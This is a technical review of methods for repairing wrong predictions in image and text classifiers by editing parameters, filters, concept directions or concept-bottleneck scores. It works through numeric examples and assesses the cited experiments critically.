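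Finally, a random search adjusts d and λ until the average KL divergence on the top images is between 0.25 and 0.35. This is a substantial change, since with two classes, a fall in one class's probability from 90% to 55% gives a KL divergence of about 0.29.

### How selective the steps are

To measure selectivity, Matena and Raffel divided the average KL divergence on a component's top 128 examples by the average on other examples. For the BERT models they used steps of length 0.1 and 10,000 random examples. They tried both signs and kept the higher ratio. For ResNet-50 they compared the top images with all 30,000 held-out images and averaged over six searches for d and λ. They also ran each version of NPEFF on the other type of network, which gave these median ratios:

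| Network | Low-rank version | Diagonal version |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentence pairs | 7.64 | 5.26 |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 2.45 | 4.81 |

The two versions construct their steps differently, so the gap between columns may not come from the components alone.

A ratio could also be high because a component's top examples are sensitive to any change. As a control, Matena and Raffel computed the same ratio for the norms of the PEFs, which measure this sensitivity. With two classes, the norm ratio is also the KL ratio that small steps in random directions would give on average. For all three networks, the KL ratios tended to be clearly higher than the norm ratios, so the direction of the step matters.

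The average effect is larger on the top examples, but most of the total effect falls on other examples. At a ratio of 7.64, the top 128 examples account for only about 2% of the total KL divergence over the 50,000 held-out sentence pairs. Some of the rest falls, as expected, on pairs that use the component less strongly, but an engineer cannot assume that the remaining examples are unaffected.

The revision adds comparisons with other methods. On SmolLM2, Matena and Raffel took steps of length 20, which would be about 0.001 per parameter if spread evenly. They compared each component's top 16 examples with 1,000 random ones, using 128 components per task (32 components and 200 random examples for CLINC150). They again kept the better sign. The table's entries are geometric means of the KL ratios, and its last row uses the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the gradients.

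| Method | SST2 | YAT | CLINC150 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
| G-NPEFF | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
| Gradient clustering | 3.8 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |
| SVD of gradients | 5.6 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

The norm ratios for NPEFF were between 0.82 and 0.95, so its top examples were slightly less sensitive than average. General sensitivity therefore cannot explain the results. The SVD did poorly even though Matena and Raffel ranked its top examples in three ways and used the best. They suggest that the centre of a gradient cluster mixes several factors that influence the same predictions, which would make steps along it less selective.

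Some differences are too small to rank the methods. With five random seeds, NPEFF's ratio ranged from 13.2 to 16.5 on SST2 and from 9.4 to 21.6 on CLINC150, so its lead over gradient clustering on CLINC150 could be chance. Its lead on SST2 is unlikely to be chance, and it was wider on GPT2 Medium, at 37.0 compared with 3.8. G-NPEFF's small advantage on SmolLM2 is plausible because the method targets whatever drives the predicted class, and disturbing that changes predictions most. The comparison omits sparse autoencoders because they offer no corresponding way to change the parameters.

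Changing parameters along learned directions has also had selective effects in a toy network small enough to check completely. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) introduced L3D in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. The method looks for parameter directions that explain how a network's output on one example could move toward or away from its output on another. Their toy network squeezes five input features into two activations. A step along one direction mainly changed the outputs for inputs with the matching feature and slightly affected overlapping features. A long enough step switched off that feature's computation entirely, though they warn that this is less straightforward in more complex networks.

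### The same KL divergence for a correction and a worse error

All these tests measure how far predictions move, not whether they improve. The KL relation cannot predict improvement either, because the sign of δ cancels, as with the dim zebra. A short derivation for a two-class classifier shows the consequence for repair.

Let m be the margin, p the probability of the correct class, and v the gradient of the margin with respect to the parameters. The gradient of log p is then (1 − p)v, and the gradient of log(1 − p) is −pv. Weighting the square of each by its class's probability gives

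F = p(1 − p)²vvᵀ + (1 − p)p²vvᵀ = p(1 − p)vvᵀ.

The KL estimate is therefore ½ p(1 − p)(vᵀδ)², while the margin changes by about vᵀδ. Whether the step helps depends on the sign of vᵀδ, but the KL estimate is the same for either sign because vᵀδ is squared.

Suppose a wrong prediction has a margin of −0.4, so p is about 0.40, and a step moves the margin up or down by 1.

| | Step with vᵀδ = 1 | Step with vᵀδ = −1 |
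|---|---|---|
| Estimated KL divergence | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Exact KL divergence | 0.123 | 0.109 |
| New margin | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| New probability of the correct class | 65% | 20% |
| Prediction | Corrected | Still wrong, and more confident |

The exact KL divergences differ slightly, and the helpful step has the larger one. With two classes and a margin that changes in proportion to the step, the step toward the class that the model did not choose always has the larger KL divergence. Choosing the step with the larger divergence would therefore help a wrong prediction but harm a correct one, so an engineer would still have to know which predictions are wrong.

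With more than two classes, the KL divergence also does not determine which class gains probability. In the examples for one component from NPEFF's expansion on the sentence model's errors, the second sentence typically makes a colour lighter, such as changing "yellow" to "light yellow". In all eight examples that Matena and Raffel list, the label was "neutral", but the model predicted that the second sentence follows from the first. A step that makes this prediction less likely might raise the probability of "neutral", but it might instead raise that of "contradiction", which is also wrong.

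### Examples that need opposite steps

A component describes many examples, and the sign of the parameter change that helps one may harm another. If two examples have margin gradients v and −v, their PEFs are identical up to scale, so NPEFF assigns them to the same components.

A component from the question-pair model shows how this could happen. The questions in each of its top ten pairs ask nearly the same thing, with "I" in one and "you" in the other, as in "how do i become a travel writer?" and "how do you become a travel writer?" The model predicted "duplicate" for nine of the pairs, but six of those were labeled "not duplicate". The tenth pair, about where to find gold, was labeled "duplicate", but the model predicted "not duplicate".

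Suppose that a step along this component lowers the score for "duplicate" on all ten pairs. A large enough step would correct six predictions, make three correct predictions wrong and push the tenth, already wrong, further from its label. The opposite step could correct the tenth but would push the six wrong predictions further from their labels. Matena and Raffel include this component among those with inconsistent labels, so the labels of those six pairs may be wrong. In that case, choosing the step's sign to fit the labels would make the model worse.

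### Finding the sign

Labelled errors can determine the sign of δ. For each error, one computes vᵀδ, where v is the gradient of the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. If vᵀδ is positive, a small step along δ raises the margin. NPEFF computes most of what this requires and then discards the sign. In its low-rank version, one can get v by undoing the scaling of the class gradients and subtracting the wrong class's gradient from the correct class's. In 2023, Matena and Raffel suggested that loss gradients might improve their attempts at correction.

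Chrisman and colleagues note that L3D, too, is equally likely to return a direction or its opposite. This is less of an obstacle than in NPEFF because L3D works with gradients that keep their sign. The inner product of such a gradient with a direction is positive if a small step along the direction moves the output away from the reference output, and negative if it moves the output closer. Using the correct answer as the reference would therefore give the sign needed for a repair. Chrisman and colleagues instead use another example's output as the reference, and they discard the sign by taking the absolute value when they measure a component's impact.

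The other option is to apply the step in each direction and count the correct predictions each time, which tests the step at its actual size. This method needs labels too, and the final check needs different examples, because one direction may do better on a small set by chance.

### How far the approximation reaches

The KL estimate and the gradient vᵀδ are accurate for small changes, but a repair may need a larger one. If the step in the two-class example is ten times as long, vᵀδ becomes 10 or −10. The estimated KL divergence rises a hundredfold to about 12, but the exact values are 5.1 and 3.5. The estimate keeps growing with the square of the step, while the true KL divergence grows more slowly once the model is almost certain of one class.

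Even those exact values rest on the assumption that the margin changes in proportion to the step. In a network with many layers, v changes as the parameters move, so a step that raises the margin at first may lower it later. Orthogonal rejection is limited in the same way because it removes the estimated effect on another component only near the original parameters. Matena and Raffel acknowledge that, for steps of the size used in practice, different signs may no longer give equal KL divergences.

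In the 2023 experiments, NPEFF kept only a small part of each PEF. Even for a very small step, its components can therefore miss effects that the full matrix would predict, and only running the changed network on labelled examples will reveal them.

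## Correcting wrong predictions by changing components or concept scores

### NPEFF's attempt to correct flawed rules

In 2023, Matena and Raffel tried to correct errors in their BERT sentence model. From the 64 components they had fitted to its errors, they selected those for which the model got at least 8 of the top 16 examples wrong. They then moved the parameters along each selected component, as in their guided perturbations, but with steps of length 0.3 instead of 0.1. By the KL formula, tripling the step length should move predictions about nine times as far.

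Of the 48 components that Matena and Raffel judged to represent incorrect rules, four raised the model's accuracy by at least 0.5%. Only about 26 of the 64 new components meet the selection criterion, so they may also have perturbed the 512 original components, about 22 of which meet it. That would bring the total to 48.

The paper does not report how many errors the steps corrected or how many correct predictions they turned into errors. On 50,000 sentence pairs, a gain of half a percentage point would be a net gain of 250 correct predictions, which could hide many new errors. The paper also does not identify the examples used to measure accuracy, which may be the same ones used to choose the four successful components.

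How much this matters depends on the number of examples. Suppose each step changes whether 5% of the predictions are correct, with gains and losses equally likely. With 2,000 examples, a step would then have about a one in six chance of raising accuracy by at least 0.5 points (10 predictions) through luck, so about 8 of 48 useless steps would appear to help. With 50,000 examples, luck would almost never raise accuracy by 0.5 points.

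Even a real gain would not show that a step had repaired a particular rule. The model learned from one collection of sentence pairs, and Matena and Raffel looked for its errors in another. They list top examples for three of the flawed components, and all 20 errors among them are pairs labelled "neutral" that the model labelled differently. A step that made the model more likely to answer "neutral" in general could therefore raise accuracy without specifically affecting any of these rules. Comparing the gain on a component's own examples with the gain on other examples would have helped to show whether the step had repaired a rule or only made "neutral" answers more likely.

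One of the three components also shows why a flawed rule is hard to correct. The model seems to infer people's moods or purposes from what they are doing. It infers that a man waterskiing is having fun, although the label is "neutral". It infers the same about two girls laughing together, which matches the label. Of the eight examples listed for this component, the model gets five wrong and three right, so weakening the rule could make it get those three wrong.

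Matena and Raffel call the experiment mostly a proof of concept. In the 2026 revision, they warn that modifying behaviours at scale could also remove rare but appropriate ones, and they recommend checking the modified model on a large, diverse set of examples.

### Finding the concept to blame

NPEFF's PEFs do not use correct labels, so they cannot show which way to push a component. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to find that direction. Its method looks for concepts that mislead an image classifier, such as the background behind a bird. It requires the correct class of each image in a held-out set, but nobody has to label the backgrounds or know in advance that they mislead the classifier.

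The method first uses CRAFT's factorization of activations to find a set of directions for each class. It then examines false negatives and false positives. For the class "waterbird", a false negative is a waterbird that the classifier calls something else, and a false positive is another bird that it calls a waterbird.

Vitry and colleagues reason that a missed waterbird still looks like a waterbird, so the classifier probably missed it because the background had no water. A landbird mistaken for a waterbird doesn't look like one, so the water behind it probably caused the error. A misleading concept should therefore be absent from false negatives and present in false positives.

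To measure this, they change the activations a of each misclassified image in the direction that reduces its loss:

a′ = a − d∇L.

L is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the activations, and d sets the size of the step. They call this a gradient probe, and it leaves the network's weights unchanged. They then set negative activations to zero and compare which concepts are active (have a strength above zero) before and after the step.

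A concept's bias score is the average of two numbers. One is the share of false negatives in which the probe switches the concept on, minus the share in which it switches the concept off. The other is the share of false positives in which the probe switches it off, minus the share in which it switches it on. In an invented case, a classifier misses 10 zebras and mistakes 10 other animals for zebras:

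| Concept | Active in missed zebras, before and after | Active in false "zebras", before and after | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry grass | 1, then 9 | 9, then 2 | (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75 |
| Stripes | 8, then 9 | 3, then 1 | (0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.15 |

Vitry and colleagues treat any concept with a score above 0.55 as misleading, which here singles out dry grass.

The reasoning fails if the classifier doesn't detect the property that defines the class. In a dim photograph of a zebra, the stripes are weak, so the probe would add stripes. If the classifier also mistakes tigers for zebras because of their stripes, the probe would remove stripes from the tiger images. Stripes would then get a high bias score, and an engineer who trusted that score would remove a concept the classifier needs.

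The probe also needs enough errors to average over. It uses a large step, d = 20,000, because the scores became more reliable as the step grew and then levelled off.

### What removing the concepts achieves

Vitry and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which an irrelevant property matches the class in 95% of the training images. The property is the background in Waterbirds, gender in CelebA (where the task is to recognize blond hair), and colour in Coloured MNIST (where the task is to recognize digits).

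On Waterbirds, background reliably dominated concepts with scores above 0.55, filling more than 80% of their most typical crops on average. A separate image classifier assigned labels such as "bamboo" to the crops for one landbird concept, and "wave" and "sea" to those for one waterbird concept.

Vitry and colleagues then subtracted the flagged concepts from the activations of every test image and rescaled the activations to their original length. This intervention acts like a permanent filter because they applied it to every image. The worst group in the table is the combination of class and irrelevant property, such as waterbirds on land, with the lowest accuracy.

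| | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, unchanged | 82.1% | 45.9% |
| Waterbirds, flagged concepts removed | 86.4% | 63.8% |
| Waterbirds, random concepts removed | 84.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA, unchanged | 95.3% | 43.4% |
| CelebA, flagged concepts removed | 94.9% | 53.8% |
| CelebA, random concepts removed | 94.1% | 45.4% |

On Waterbirds, the intervention raised overall accuracy by 4.3 points, so it corrected more predictions than it broke. Removing random concepts raised overall accuracy by 2.7 points, so much of the gain may not depend on finding the right concepts. The gain for the worst group does depend on finding them, because removing random concepts slightly lowered that group's accuracy.

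The CelebA result is a cleaner test in one respect, because Vitry and colleagues reused their settings unchanged. They had chosen those settings with the help of Waterbirds, where they could check concepts against the true backgrounds. But the intervention probably broke more predictions on CelebA than it corrected. The test set has only 180 blond men, so if they are the worst group, a gain of 10.4 points means about 19 more correct predictions. The test set also contains 9,767 women who are not blond, so the 0.4-point fall in overall accuracy means a net loss of at least 40 correct predictions.

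The concepts removed on CelebA were also only weakly related to gender. One concept flagged for the class "blond" showed long blond hair. Vitry and colleagues think it may represent the length or shape of the hair more than its colour. If it also represents colour, removing it takes away some of the evidence the task requires.

On Coloured MNIST, the intervention lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on which held-out set was used to find the concepts. The researchers suspect that colour and digit shape share directions in this network, so removing one damages the other.

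They also ran the method on classifiers that had no colour bias because they were trained on randomly coloured digits. The method still flagged between one and two concepts per classifier on average, and removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%. A high bias score is therefore a reason to test removing a concept, but the removal is justified only if it improves accuracy on other labelled images.

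### Predicting the effect of each component on the margin

A more direct way to find the component responsible for an error is to remove components and see how the margin changes. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, do this with a method called COAR. It uses components that the network's architecture already provides, so no decomposition is necessary. In ResNet-50, these are the 22,720 convolutional filters, each a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in an image.

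Removing a component means setting its weights to zero. Testing every combination is impossible, so COAR removes random sets of components, records the margin on a given image each time, and fits a linear formula to the results:

margin ≈ b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the components i that remain.

wᵢ estimates how much component i contributes to the margin for that image. If a wrong prediction has a margin of −0.5 and a filter contributes −0.8 to that margin, removing the filter should raise the margin to 0.3 and correct the prediction. Unlike a PEF, this estimate has a sign, because the margin depends on the correct label.

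For ResNet-50, Shah and colleagues used 100,000 random removals, each of 5% of the filters. On new random sets, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual margins, compared with 0.34 for the best alternative, which removes one component at a time. A sum of separate contributions ignores interactions between filters, so it is useful for choosing an edit but cannot replace running the edited network.

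COAR-Edit uses these contributions to choose which components to remove permanently. The user supplies target examples, whose margins should rise, and reference examples, whose margins should stay the same. For each component, the method subtracts the average contribution to the reference margins from the average contribution to the target margins, then divides the difference by its standard error to get a two-sample t-statistic. It removes the k components with the most negative statistics, and the user can choose k by testing.

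A weakness of this rule becomes visible with three invented filters, each with the same uncertainty:

| Filter | Contribution to target margin | Contribution to reference margin | Difference | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | Target margin rises, references stay the same |
| B | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | Both margins rise |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | Target stays the same, reference margins fall |

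Filter A is the one to remove, but the rule ranks filter C equally high, even though removing C doesn't help the target and harms the references. Removing filter B would help both groups, but the rule doesn't select it. An engineer could avoid this by also requiring a negative contribution to the target margin and a near-zero contribution to the reference margin. The problem may be rare when the reference images are varied, since few filters will matter much to all of them.

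### One corrected image and many new errors

Shah and colleagues first used COAR-Edit to correct single images. ResNet-50 had labelled a photograph of a ballpoint pen "keyboard", and removing three filters corrected the label. The images whose margins changed most, in either direction, also tended to show pen-like objects. Shah and colleagues report that they could correct every misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set this way, using a separate edit for each, with a median accuracy drop of at most 0.2%.

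The 100% success rate is weak evidence of repair, because each edit was chosen using the image it had to correct. Even a small drop in accuracy matters, because the validation set contains 50,000 images, and a fall of 0.2 percentage points would be a net loss of 100 correct predictions to fix one image. These results also don't show what would happen if someone combined the edits for thousands of errors in one network.

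The other experiments are more convincing because Shah and colleagues chose the edits on a few examples and measured success on different ones.

| Target | Components removed | Target accuracy before | Target accuracy after | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group in Waterbirds | 210 | 64% | 83% | No drop in overall accuracy |
| Worst group in CelebA | 26 | 47% | 85% | 5% drop in overall accuracy |
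| Images with a planted blue square | 25 | 37% | 84% | Changed by no more than 1% on images without the square |

In the last experiment, the researchers put a blue square on half of the aeroplane training pictures. The network learned to associate the square with aeroplanes, and adding it to other test pictures cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. Using ten pairs of pictures, with and without the square, COAR-Edit found 25 filters whose removal restored most of the lost accuracy.

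Shah and colleagues obtained a similar result with CLIP, which can misidentify an object if the picture includes a misleading word. They chose the edit using pictures with words added by computer, and it raised accuracy on such pictures from 51% to 89%. It also raised accuracy on photographs with real written words from 54% to 86%, although they had not used these photographs to choose the edit.

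In these successes, many errors shared a single cause, a planted square or a written word, that the network can do without. Ordinary errors often have no such cause. With the pen and the keyboard, for example, the filters behind the error probably also help to recognize other objects.

Several of the methods have been tested on Waterbirds, so their results for the worst group can be compared. Gentile and colleagues' method, SITH, removes background terms from CLIP's weights. The last row gives a result that Vitry and colleagues quote from earlier work, in which researchers retrained only the network's final layer.

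| Method | Network | What the user must provide | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient probes | ResNet-18 | Class labels | 45.9% | 63.8% |
| SITH | CLIP | The knowledge that background misleads | 47.9% | 70.6% |
| COAR-Edit | ResNet-50 | 20 training images from each group | 64% | 83% |
| Last-layer retraining | ResNet-50 | Group labels for a validation set | Not given | 92.9% |

The methods can't be ranked exactly from the table because the networks and starting points differ. The first three gained between 18 and 23 points, although they required different amounts of information. Retraining ended almost 10 points above COAR-Edit on the same type of network, so an engineer who has group labels and can retrain the final layer would need another reason to edit components, such as to learn what caused the errors.

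Shah and colleagues edited networks only by removing components, to test whether COAR's estimates are useful. They don't claim that removal is the best way to edit a network, and they suggest combining the estimates with further training.

### Reading a concept and writing it

Changing the strength of a concept in the activations requires choosing a direction, whereas removing a filter does not. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, point out that each concept has two directions, which researchers often confuse. The encoding direction is the pattern that the network adds to the activations when the concept is present. The decoding direction is the filter that measures how much of the concept the activations contain.

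The two differ whenever the writing directions of several concepts overlap. Suppose that a network writes an outline as (1, 0) and stripes as (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with an outline of strength 2 and stripes of strength 1 then has the activations

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

Using the writing direction to read the stripes gives 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.2, more than twice the correct strength, because part of the outline also lies along that direction. The correct reading direction must give 0 for outlines and 1 for stripes of strength 1. This is (0, 1.25), which gives 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 here. The reading direction for outlines is (1, −0.75).

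The opposite mistake damages a correction. An engineer who wants to raise the stripes from 1 to 2 might add either direction:

| Direction added | New activations | Strength of stripes | Strength of outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing direction (0.6, 0.8) | (3.2, 1.6) | 2 | 2 |
| Reading direction (0, 1.25) | (2.6, 2.05) | 2.56 | 1.06 |

The writing direction has the desired effect and leaves the outline unchanged. The reading direction raises the stripes too far and removes almost half of the outline. If the classifier needs the outline to recognize a zebra, this correction could cause a new error.

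Besides overlap, the reading and writing directions can differ because activations can contain noise unrelated to any concept, which a good reading direction has to cancel. The weights of a classifier trained to detect a concept may therefore be a poor choice for adding that concept to the activations. With labelled examples, one can instead estimate the writing direction by subtracting the average activations of examples without the concept from the average of those with it.

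Doumanoglou and colleagues learn both reading and writing directions without concept labels. Their method, EDDP, finds reading directions by grouping activations that point in similar directions, and learns a threshold for each reading direction, above which the concept counts as present. It then estimates the corresponding writing directions from the activations and the readings.

EDDP also uses the network's own predictions to guide the search. It searches for concepts that leave the classifier uncertain when every concept is exactly at its threshold. This favours concepts that influence the prediction over ones that merely describe the image. Because EDDP does not reconstruct the activations, it can ignore parts that no useful concept explains. Doumanoglou and colleagues report that it found the correct pairs in synthetic data where earlier methods failed. They also use the pairs to explain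 a network's predictions and correct some of its errors.

### Correcting a deepfake detector

In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) applied EDDP to a network that classifies face images as real or fake. They learned 16 concepts from one of its later layers and named each one based on where in the face it appeared and how it affected the prediction. For example, one concept around the mouth pushed predictions toward "fake", and one around the nose pushed them toward "real". Four of the 16 had almost no effect on predictions.

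To test whether the concepts control the prediction, they split each image's activations into a neutral base, in which every concept is at its threshold, and a set of concept strengths. They then combined the base of one image with the strengths of another. In 87.34% of cases, the network gave the combination the same label as the image that supplied the strengths. This suggests the concepts carry most of the information behind the prediction. But with two equally common labels, two unrelated images would already share a label about half the time, which makes the result less impressive.

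In the other test, the researchers took misclassified images and added or removed concepts to push each prediction toward the correct label. This corrected 99.8% of the predictions. As with COAR-Edit's corrections of single images, the high rate is weak evidence of repair, because the researchers already knew that each prediction was wrong and which label was right. With only two classes, anyone who knows that a prediction is wrong can correct it by giving the other label, without looking inside the network.

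The same interventions would presumably turn correct predictions into wrong ones just as easily. Vanian and colleagues do not report testing them on correct predictions, which is reasonable for a study of explanations but leaves the side effects unknown. They also chose 16 concepts partly because that number worked well for correcting errors, so the 99.8% may be slightly optimistic even as a measure of control.

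Turning this into a repair would require a rule that decides from the image alone which concepts to change. For instance, an engineer might find that the mouth concept appears in many real videos with poor lighting, and reduce its strength whenever the lighting is poor. The engineer could then test the rule on other images by counting how many predictions it corrects and how many it newly breaks.

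### Correcting the scores in a concept bottleneck

Concept bottleneck models make such changes easier to understand, because each input to the final layer is the score of a named concept. A person changes that score directly, so they don't have to choose between reading and writing directions. Older designs need training images with concept labels, but newer ones can convert an existing classifier. As Doumanoglou and colleagues describe, the newer designs keep most of the original network frozen, add a layer that translates its activations into concept scores, and train a new final layer with few non-zero weights. Some use CLIP instead of human concept labels.

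A person can correct such a model with an intervention, which changes a concept score for a single image, or an edit, which changes a weight in the final layer. The invented classifier works like a bottleneck with two concepts. The edit corrected its prediction for a zebra but made it mislabel a tiger.

Corrections to Label-Free CBM, a model of the newer kind that Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023, show the same trade-off on real images. The changes fixed 38 wrong predictions but made 17 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 21. Side effects cancelled almost half of the benefit, even though the concepts had names and a person could see which ones contributed to each error.

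Multimodal CBM, from June 2026, has much higher figures. Corrections to its concepts fixed 41.08% of its errors on ImageNet and changed 2.67% of its correct predictions. Because these percentages refer to groups of different sizes, the net effect depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. Here is the result for 1,000 images at three possible starting accuracies:

| Correct before | Errors corrected | Correct predictions broken | Net change |
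|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 103 | 20 | +83 |
| 900 | 41 | 24 | +17 |
| 950 | 21 | 25 | −4 |

The gain disappears at about 94% accuracy, because a very accurate model has few errors to correct and many correct predictions that could become wrong.

Whether such a rate would hold for a deployed classifier depends on where the corrected scores come from. If they come from the true concept labels of each test image, the rate measures how much the model would improve if it were given correct information about whether every image shows stripes, hooves or dry grass. A deployed system has no such labels, so a person or another model would have to supply the scores. A person would be slow and would need a way to choose which images to inspect, while another model would add its own errors. Someone who can recognize all the concepts in a photograph can often name the animal too, so corrections by a person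 are most useful where the concepts are easier to judge than the class, as when a volunteer can describe a bird's beak and wing colour but doesn't know the species.

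## Correcting wrong predictions by rewriting weights directly

The corrections described so far start from a list of components, such as learned directions, existing filters or named concept scores. An engineer can instead specify how the network should treat a few examples and calculate a weight change that makes it do so. If such edits correct errors well, repairing a classifier doesn't require recovering its components first.

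### Making a layer treat snow as road

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, wanted an image classifier to recognize vehicles on snowy roads. They changed one layer so that it processes snow the way it processes road, using a method Bau and colleagues had developed for image generators. The method treats a layer as a memory that converts one pattern of activations, the key, into another, the value. In a linear layer, the value is the weight matrix W times the key. The edit replaces W with W′, which converts the key for snow into the value for road.

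One pair of images, called an exemplar, is enough to calculate the edit. Santurkar and colleagues took a photograph of a police van, marked the road and covered it with a snow texture. The snowy version supplies the keys k\*, which are the activations just before the layer. The original version supplies the values v\*, which are the activations just after it. The method then minimizes

Σ ‖v\* − f(k\*; W′)‖, where W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ,

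summed over the positions that show the road. Here f is the layer, d is the main direction of the snow keys, and C is a matrix that records which keys occur in other images. The only unknown is Λ, the change in the layer's output. This is a rank-one edit, meaning that it adds the same pattern Λ for every input and only the amount varies. In a linear layer, a key k receives the amount (C⁻¹d)ᵀk.

Suppose each key has two numbers, one for white surfaces and one for flat ground, and snowy road has the key (0.8, 0.6). Flat ground is more common than white surfaces in other images, so let C have 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The table shows how much of the edit reaches each key, relative to snowy road.

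| Key | Ignoring C | Using C |
|---|---|---|
| Snowy road (0.8, 0.6) | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary road (0, 1) | 60% | 21% |
| White wall (1, 0) | 80% | 110% |

Using C protects ordinary roads, which are common, but increases the effect on white walls, which are rare. Such an edit will therefore tend to have side effects on unusual images that have something in common with snow.

Editing with the police van exemplar lowered the error rate on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, while fine-tuning (further training) on the same image did not. To look for side effects, Santurkar and colleagues checked the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow. The classifier got 227 of them right before the edit and 224 afterwards.

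They also edited CLIP, which misclassified household objects as "iPod" when a piece of paper with that word was attached to them. An edit that maps the written word to a blank area corrected all the errors, although the test had only six images. Fine-tuning also corrected many of them but caused damage, such as lower accuracy on pictures of real iPods.

For a larger test, Santurkar and colleagues changed the texture of one concept throughout a dataset, for example by turning wheels into wooden wheels. They considered only images that the classifier had got right before the change, and measured

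errors corrected = (errors before the edit − errors after it) / errors before the edit.

This measure is negative if an edit causes more errors than it fixes. With three exemplars from a single class, editing often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the exemplars' own class but usually caused more errors than it fixed in the others. This is probably because fine-tuning uses the class label, so it teaches the network that the pictures show a car, for example. Editing uses no label and teaches the network that an object in the pictures is a wheel, which also helps it recognize other classes with wheels, such as scooters.

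To limit side effects on ordinary images, the researchers rejected any settings that lowered standard test accuracy by more than 0.25%. If that limit is in percentage points, it allows a net loss of up to 125 correct predictions on 50,000 images.

The method requires the engineer to know which concept causes the errors, where it appears in the image and what the network should treat it as, which inspecting a component might have revealed. The engineer also has to judge whether the edit makes sense for every class, since a classifier may need snow to recognize a ski.

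### Choosing weights from a single error

Yang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (NeurIPS 2024) that engineers often lack this knowledge. Their method needs only a misclassified image and its correct label. It edits vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and exchange information between them. Fine-tuning all the weights on one image can make the network fit that image and little else, so the method selects a small set of weights and fine-tunes only those.

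A second network selects which weights to fine-tune. To train it, Yang and colleagues created artificial errors by pasting a patch from an unrelated image onto a photograph, which tends to change the classifier's prediction. The second network learns to select weights whose fine-tuning restores the original prediction, with a penalty for selecting too many. To repair a real error, the engineer uses the correct label in place of the original prediction.

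Yang and colleagues chose which layers to edit by weighing generalization (correcting similar images) against locality (leaving unrelated predictions alone). They fine-tuned groups of three consecutive layers in turn, using 100 photographs of volleyball that the network had labelled "basketball". The eighth to tenth feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately, gave the best trade-off. Editing the attention layers, which exchange information between patches, harmed unrelated predictions more. A threshold controls how many weights the method selects, and raising it favours locality over generalization.

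The selected weights differ from image to image and need no interpretation. The method chooses them because changing them corrects the prediction, regardless of what the network stores there. This avoids the problem Hase and colleagues found with facts in language models, where locating a fact barely helped predict where an edit would succeed.

### Class vectors

Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, calculate a direction from averages. A class vector is the average of a class's last-layer activations after fine-tuning minus the average for the same images before it:

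κ = average after fine-tuning − average before fine-tuning.

To isolate snow, they compute one vector for snowy pictures of an object and another for ordinary pictures of it, and subtract:

z = λ(κ for snowy buses − κ for buses).

Whatever the two have in common cancels out, and a negative λ removes the remaining difference. The examples show which pictures contain snow, so the engineer knows which direction to move in.

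The engineer can use z in two ways. An intervention adds z to the activations of any image whose activations are similar enough to the class average. An edit briefly trains a few weights so that the network produces the shifted activations itself. Kim and Do tested both on pictures of seven kinds of object in snow, using three sizes of vision transformer. The table gives the percentage classified correctly.

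| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 55.2 | 53.4 | 60.2 |
| Retraining with class labels | 55.8 | 55.8 | 75.3 |
| Random direction | 26.2 | 16.2 | 49.7 |
| DirMatch | 72.0 | 73.9 | 74.6 |
| Class vectors, intervention | 69.7 | 72.2 | 71.3 |
| Class vectors, edit | 72.7 | 76.2 | 78.3 |

The random direction did great harm, so the gain depends on the direction of the change and not just its size. The edit's advantage over DirMatch is less certain because it is only 0.7 to 3.7 points, or at most about four of the 105 test images. DirMatch, which Kim and Do take from the 2021 work on rewriting rules, trains the network to match target activations image by image.

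These results don't include pictures without snow, so they don't show the side effects. Kim and Do argue that a class vector should hardly affect other classes, because in a well-trained network it lies nearly at right angles to their average activations. Their tests on handwritten digits support this for edits but only partly for interventions. When they made three convolutional networks forget one digit, the edits left accuracy on the other digits at 99.1% or higher. The intervention lowered that accuracy to 84.2% on one of them, ResNet-50.

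### Language models as editors

Language models can now choose the weight changes themselves. In November 2026, Ropinski and Kranz tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and three open-weight models as editors of image classifiers. They gave them three kinds of request:

| Request | Example | Support images |
|---|---|---|
| Move a concept to another class | Treat one bird species as belonging to the other class | 5 |
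| Fix a confusion | Stop labelling images of class A as class B | 8 |
| Fix a subgroup | Recognize sketches of a class that the network gets wrong | 8 |

Only the last two fix existing errors. The support images come with the label they should receive. Another 64 reference images come with the network's current predictions, which should stay the same.

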